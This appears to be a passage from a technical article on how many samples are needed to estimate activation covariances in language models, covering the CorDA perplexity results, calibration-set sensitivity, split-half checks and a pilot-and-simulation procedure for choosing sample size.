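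Estimating a task covariance from 10d samples takes 40,960 prompts when d = 4096 and each prompt contributes one vector. General text easily provides that many tokens, but a curated task can't provide that many prompts, so shrinkage is the practical remedy there.

A computer can invert a covariance matrix accurately even when it was estimated from too few vectors. *Learn Here, Move Less Elsewhere* (2026) inverts a 4,096-dimensional covariance computed from all the non-padding tokens of 2,048 examples. It adds 1% of the average variance to the diagonal and doubles this amount until the matrix times its computed inverse is close enough to the identity. This guards against rounding error but can't reveal sampling error, because at n = 2d the largest noise eigenvalue is only about 34 times the smallest, and a matrix with that ratio is easy to invert accurately.

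### Thirty-two samples may be thousands of vectors

Papers on compressing and fine-tuning models often report good results from a few dozen or a few hundred samples. A sample in these papers is usually a whole text, and every token contributes a vector, so there are far more vectors than samples. *A3* (2025), a method for compressing attention layers, uses 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens. That makes 262,144 vectors, or 64 per dimension at d = 4096, and its matrices were always invertible.

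Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the number of samples directly in *Dynamic Context-oriented Decomposition for Task-aware Low-rank Adaptation*. Their method, CorDA++, extends the earlier CorDA, which uses activation covariances to choose the starting point for fine-tuning. CorDA multiplies each weight matrix by the uncentred covariance C of its inputs, splits the product into components ranked by strength, and multiplies by C⁻¹ to undo the first step. If the covariance captures what a task needs, deleting the weakest components should do little harm.

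One experiment deleted the weakest 1,024 components from each weight matrix of Llama 2 7B and measured perplexity (lower is better) on two text collections, WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank.

| Covariance computed from | WikiText-2 | Penn Treebank |
|---|---|---|
| 256 samples of the test collection | 6.35 | 22.28 |
| 32 samples of the test collection | 6.62 | 22.68 |
| 256 samples of the other collection | 8.69 | 29.69 |
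| No covariance used | 73.92 | 763.44 |

For this use, the choice of text mattered far more than the number of samples. Before any deletion, perplexity was 5.47 on WikiText-2 and between 20 and 21 on Penn Treebank. Using an eighth as many samples raised perplexity by 0.27 points on WikiText-2 and 0.40 on Penn Treebank, while using the wrong collection raised it by 2.34 and 7.41 points.

Each sample supplies one activation vector per token, so the method's data matrix has B × L columns for B samples of L tokens each. The result therefore doesn't mean that 32 activation vectors are enough. Yang and colleagues give B for this test but not L. At 2,048 tokens per sample, the length used by *A3*, 32 samples would supply 65,536 vectors, or 16 for each of the 4,096 dimensions. Anything over 128 tokens per sample would give more vectors than dimensions, though the vectors would not be independent.

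The test is also lenient because it keeps about three quarters of the components in a typical 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, so the covariance only has to be accurate enough to separate the least useful quarter from the rest. An estimate could achieve this even if its leading eigenvector were far from the true direction. Because C is uncentred, it also reflects the mean activation, which is much easier to estimate from a small sample than the directions of variation are.

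Sampling noise in CorDA's covariances has a small effect on fine-tuning results. Yang and colleagues drew several batches of 256 samples and, for each layer, chose the covariance that scored best on a measure of how compactly it captured the task. The fine-tuned model solved 50.4% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, when they drew one batch, 51.9% when they chose from five, and 52.0% when they chose from ten.

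Final accuracy can be even less sensitive to the number of examples. *Direction or Magnitude?* (2026) fine-tunes models within a subspace estimated from activations. Average accuracy on eight commonsense benchmarks stayed between 88.3% and 88.5% as the number of calibration examples rose from 16 to 1,024, while calibration time rose from 73 seconds to 31 minutes. Sixteen examples are evidently enough for this use, but the subspace estimated from them may still be inaccurate, because fine-tuning might work about equally well in a less accurate subspace. Repeating the experiment with a random subspace would help test this.

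Some methods avoid the problem by using a separate sample for each matrix. *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* (2026) computes its task covariance from 256 queries and its background covariance from 2,000 texts that the model generates. Only the background covariance has to be inverted for whitening, so it makes sense to estimate it from the larger sample.

### Choosing n for a new task

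The formulas require the size of the spike, which nobody knows in advance. The earlier check, which compares the leading directions from two random halves of the prompts, works without it. The absolute cosine between those two directions is about equal to c, the squared cosine between each half's direction and the true one. It therefore estimates the accuracy of a direction computed from n/2 prompts.

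The full sample does better than either half. For a strong spike, c/(1 − c) is roughly proportional to n, so doubling the sample roughly doubles it. With 2,460 prompts in the running example, the halves should have a cosine of about 0.82. The ratio is then 0.82/0.18, or about 4.5, for each half and about 9 for the full sample, so the full sample's c is about 0.9. Near the detection threshold, this rule gives values that are too low. At 64 prompts, the halves' cosine of 0.056 gives an estimate of 0.11 for the full sample, but the true value is 0.15.

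*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) shows the value of this check, though for the covariance of gradients instead of activations. It used 2,000 text prefixes for five smaller models but only 200 each for its three largest, and for those three the 128 leading directions were not stable between halves of the sample. It still reports that about 96 to 107 directions held 95% of the variance, but says these counts describe the sample and not the population.

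Simulation can supply what the split can't, namely the smallest direction that a given sample would reveal. A workable procedure combines the two:

1. **Run a pilot.** Take about 64 prompts with one vector each, and leave out coordinates with massive activations. If the leading eigenvalue passes a test, use it to estimate the spike and carry the uncertainty through to n. In the running example, one standard deviation either way gives a spike between 13 and 20, so a squared cosine of 0.9 would take between about 2,050 and 3,400 prompts.
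2. **Plant a spike at the pilot's γ.** Draw 64 prompts from other tasks, choose a random direction, and add a random multiple of it to each activation vector, with a known variance. Run the whole analysis and record whether it detects the planted direction and how close the estimate comes. Repeat this a hundred times for each of several variances. If the pilot found nothing, the smallest variance detected in 90 of the 100 runs is roughly the smallest task direction it could have been expected to find.
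3. **Increase the simulated sample.** Set the planted variance to the smallest one of interest, and raise n until the estimated direction is accurate enough in most runs. Real background activations make this more reliable than the equal-variance formula.
4. **Collect the prompts and compare halves.** If their agreement is lower than the simulation predicted, double the sample. Run the same comparison on halves drawn from other tasks, since strong background directions will agree too. Set aside the prompts for any held-out test before starting, and don't count them towards n.
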